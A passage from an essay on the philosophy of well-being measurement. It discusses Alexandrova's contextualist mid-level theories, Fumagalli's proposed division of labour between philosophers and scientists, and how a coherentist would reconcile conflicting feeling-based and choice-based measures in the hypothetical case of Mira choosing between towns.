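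Alexandrova is more willing to leave the general question open. In *Fitting Science To Values And Values To Science* (2017), she says that leaving a philosophical debate unsolved and moving on has been crucial in the history of science. She is a contextualist about well-being and proposes "mid-level" theories, each an account of well-being for a certain kind of person in certain circumstances, such as children or people with a chronic illness. These theories can draw on hedonism, desire theories and list theories, but they have to be specific enough to guide measurement.

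If she is right, some conflicts between measures may not be real. A pain clinic could use reports of feeling and a transport planner could use choices, and both could be measuring the right thing for their purposes. The difficulty comes when one decision involves both contexts. In *Philosophy of Well-Being*, a discussion on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, someone asked what to do if we had to choose between promoting well-being as development economists define it and as developmental psychologists do. The reply was that this would be a new context and would need its own, more general concept, which people would have to justify on political and practical grounds. That may be the right way to decide, but it leaves open which concept to use.

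Fumagalli also worries that contexts could multiply without limit. Alexandrova denies that her view commits anyone to absurd concepts such as "left foot in November well-being", but Fumagalli replies that contextualists have given no clear test for which concepts are absurd. Lange and Grünbaum add that moving to narrower theories doesn't answer someone who denies that surveys can show what is good. That person could say that what makes a child's life go well is also a matter for philosophical reflection.

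Hersch uses Alexandrova's proposal to illustrate how iteration might work. If each context has its own theory, a health ministry can make many of its decisions about children without a general measure of well-being. But a government setting its whole budget still needs to compare the contexts. Hersch suggests keeping a general concept just for these comparisons. Its measure could be fairly rough and wouldn't have to apply to any individual, which would make it easier to build but no use for ranking Mira's towns.

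### Fumagalli's division of labour

Fumagalli proposes a compromise between the theory-first approach and coherentism. Philosophers would provide general theories of well-being, and scientists would develop measures based on them. He keeps the theory-first view that the right measure depends on which theories are correct, but he agrees with coherentists that philosophers' theories should be relevant to the science as it is practised. He also agrees with them that researchers should look for definitions and measures that fit both the best theories and the best findings, and that they may sometimes need more than one theory to evaluate a policy.

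Unlike the coherentists, Fumagalli denies that empirical research bears directly on what well-being is. This prevents one kind of circular argument, because a hedonist couldn't cite the success of diary studies as evidence for hedonism. But then it is unclear how a definition of well-being could fit the best findings. Perhaps he means only the working definitions that scientists use to design a study.

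His proposal still works best where the leading theories agree, and they disagree in Mira's case. He admits that disagreements about how much different goods contribute to well-being can make it hard to judge a policy that trades one for another, though he thinks his approach handles this problem at least as well as rival approaches do.

### When feelings and choices conflict

A coherentist would advise Mira's researcher to start by using each measure to look for faults in the other. Suppose that, before he corrects any errors, her mean feeling is 7.0 in A and 6.0 in B, but she would pay 400 a month more for B. Her choice gives him a reason to check whether the diary has missed something. He finds that he prompted her only during the day, and when he adds the evenings, which she spends alone in A, her average there falls to 6.4. He then shows her the diary, and she realises that she had forgotten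 how noisy B was and lowers her offer to 250. The measures still disagree, but by less, and he hasn't had to choose a theory.

If they still conflict after he has corrected every such error, the coherentist would ask whether the theories need to change. A hedonist should consider whether Mira's informed and lasting preference for B is a sign that something other than pleasure is good for her. A desire theorist should consider whether everything she wants is for her own sake. Both might adopt the mixed view that Parfit discussed, or each might decide that changing their theory would create too many problems elsewhere. The coherentist can ask them to be open to revising their theories, but can't make them agree on which revision is best.

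Researchers might also decide that they had been using one word for two things. Scientists once had to distinguish heat from temperature. A warm bath is cooler than a cup of boiling water, but it gives off far more heat as it cools to room temperature. Researchers could follow Bridgman's practical rule and speak of "well-being" only where the measures agree. Mira's feelings and choices both rank B above C, so they could say she is better off in B, at least by these two measures. For A, they would report how she feels and what she wants separately.

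A statistics office could publish both figures without ranking them, but a ministry that has to choose between A and B would need to give one figure priority. On a coherentist view, the ministry should treat that decision as provisional and say in advance what evidence would lead it to reconsider. For example, it might follow people's choices for now, but agree to review the rule if most of those who moved to towns like B later said they wished they had given more weight to how they would feel.
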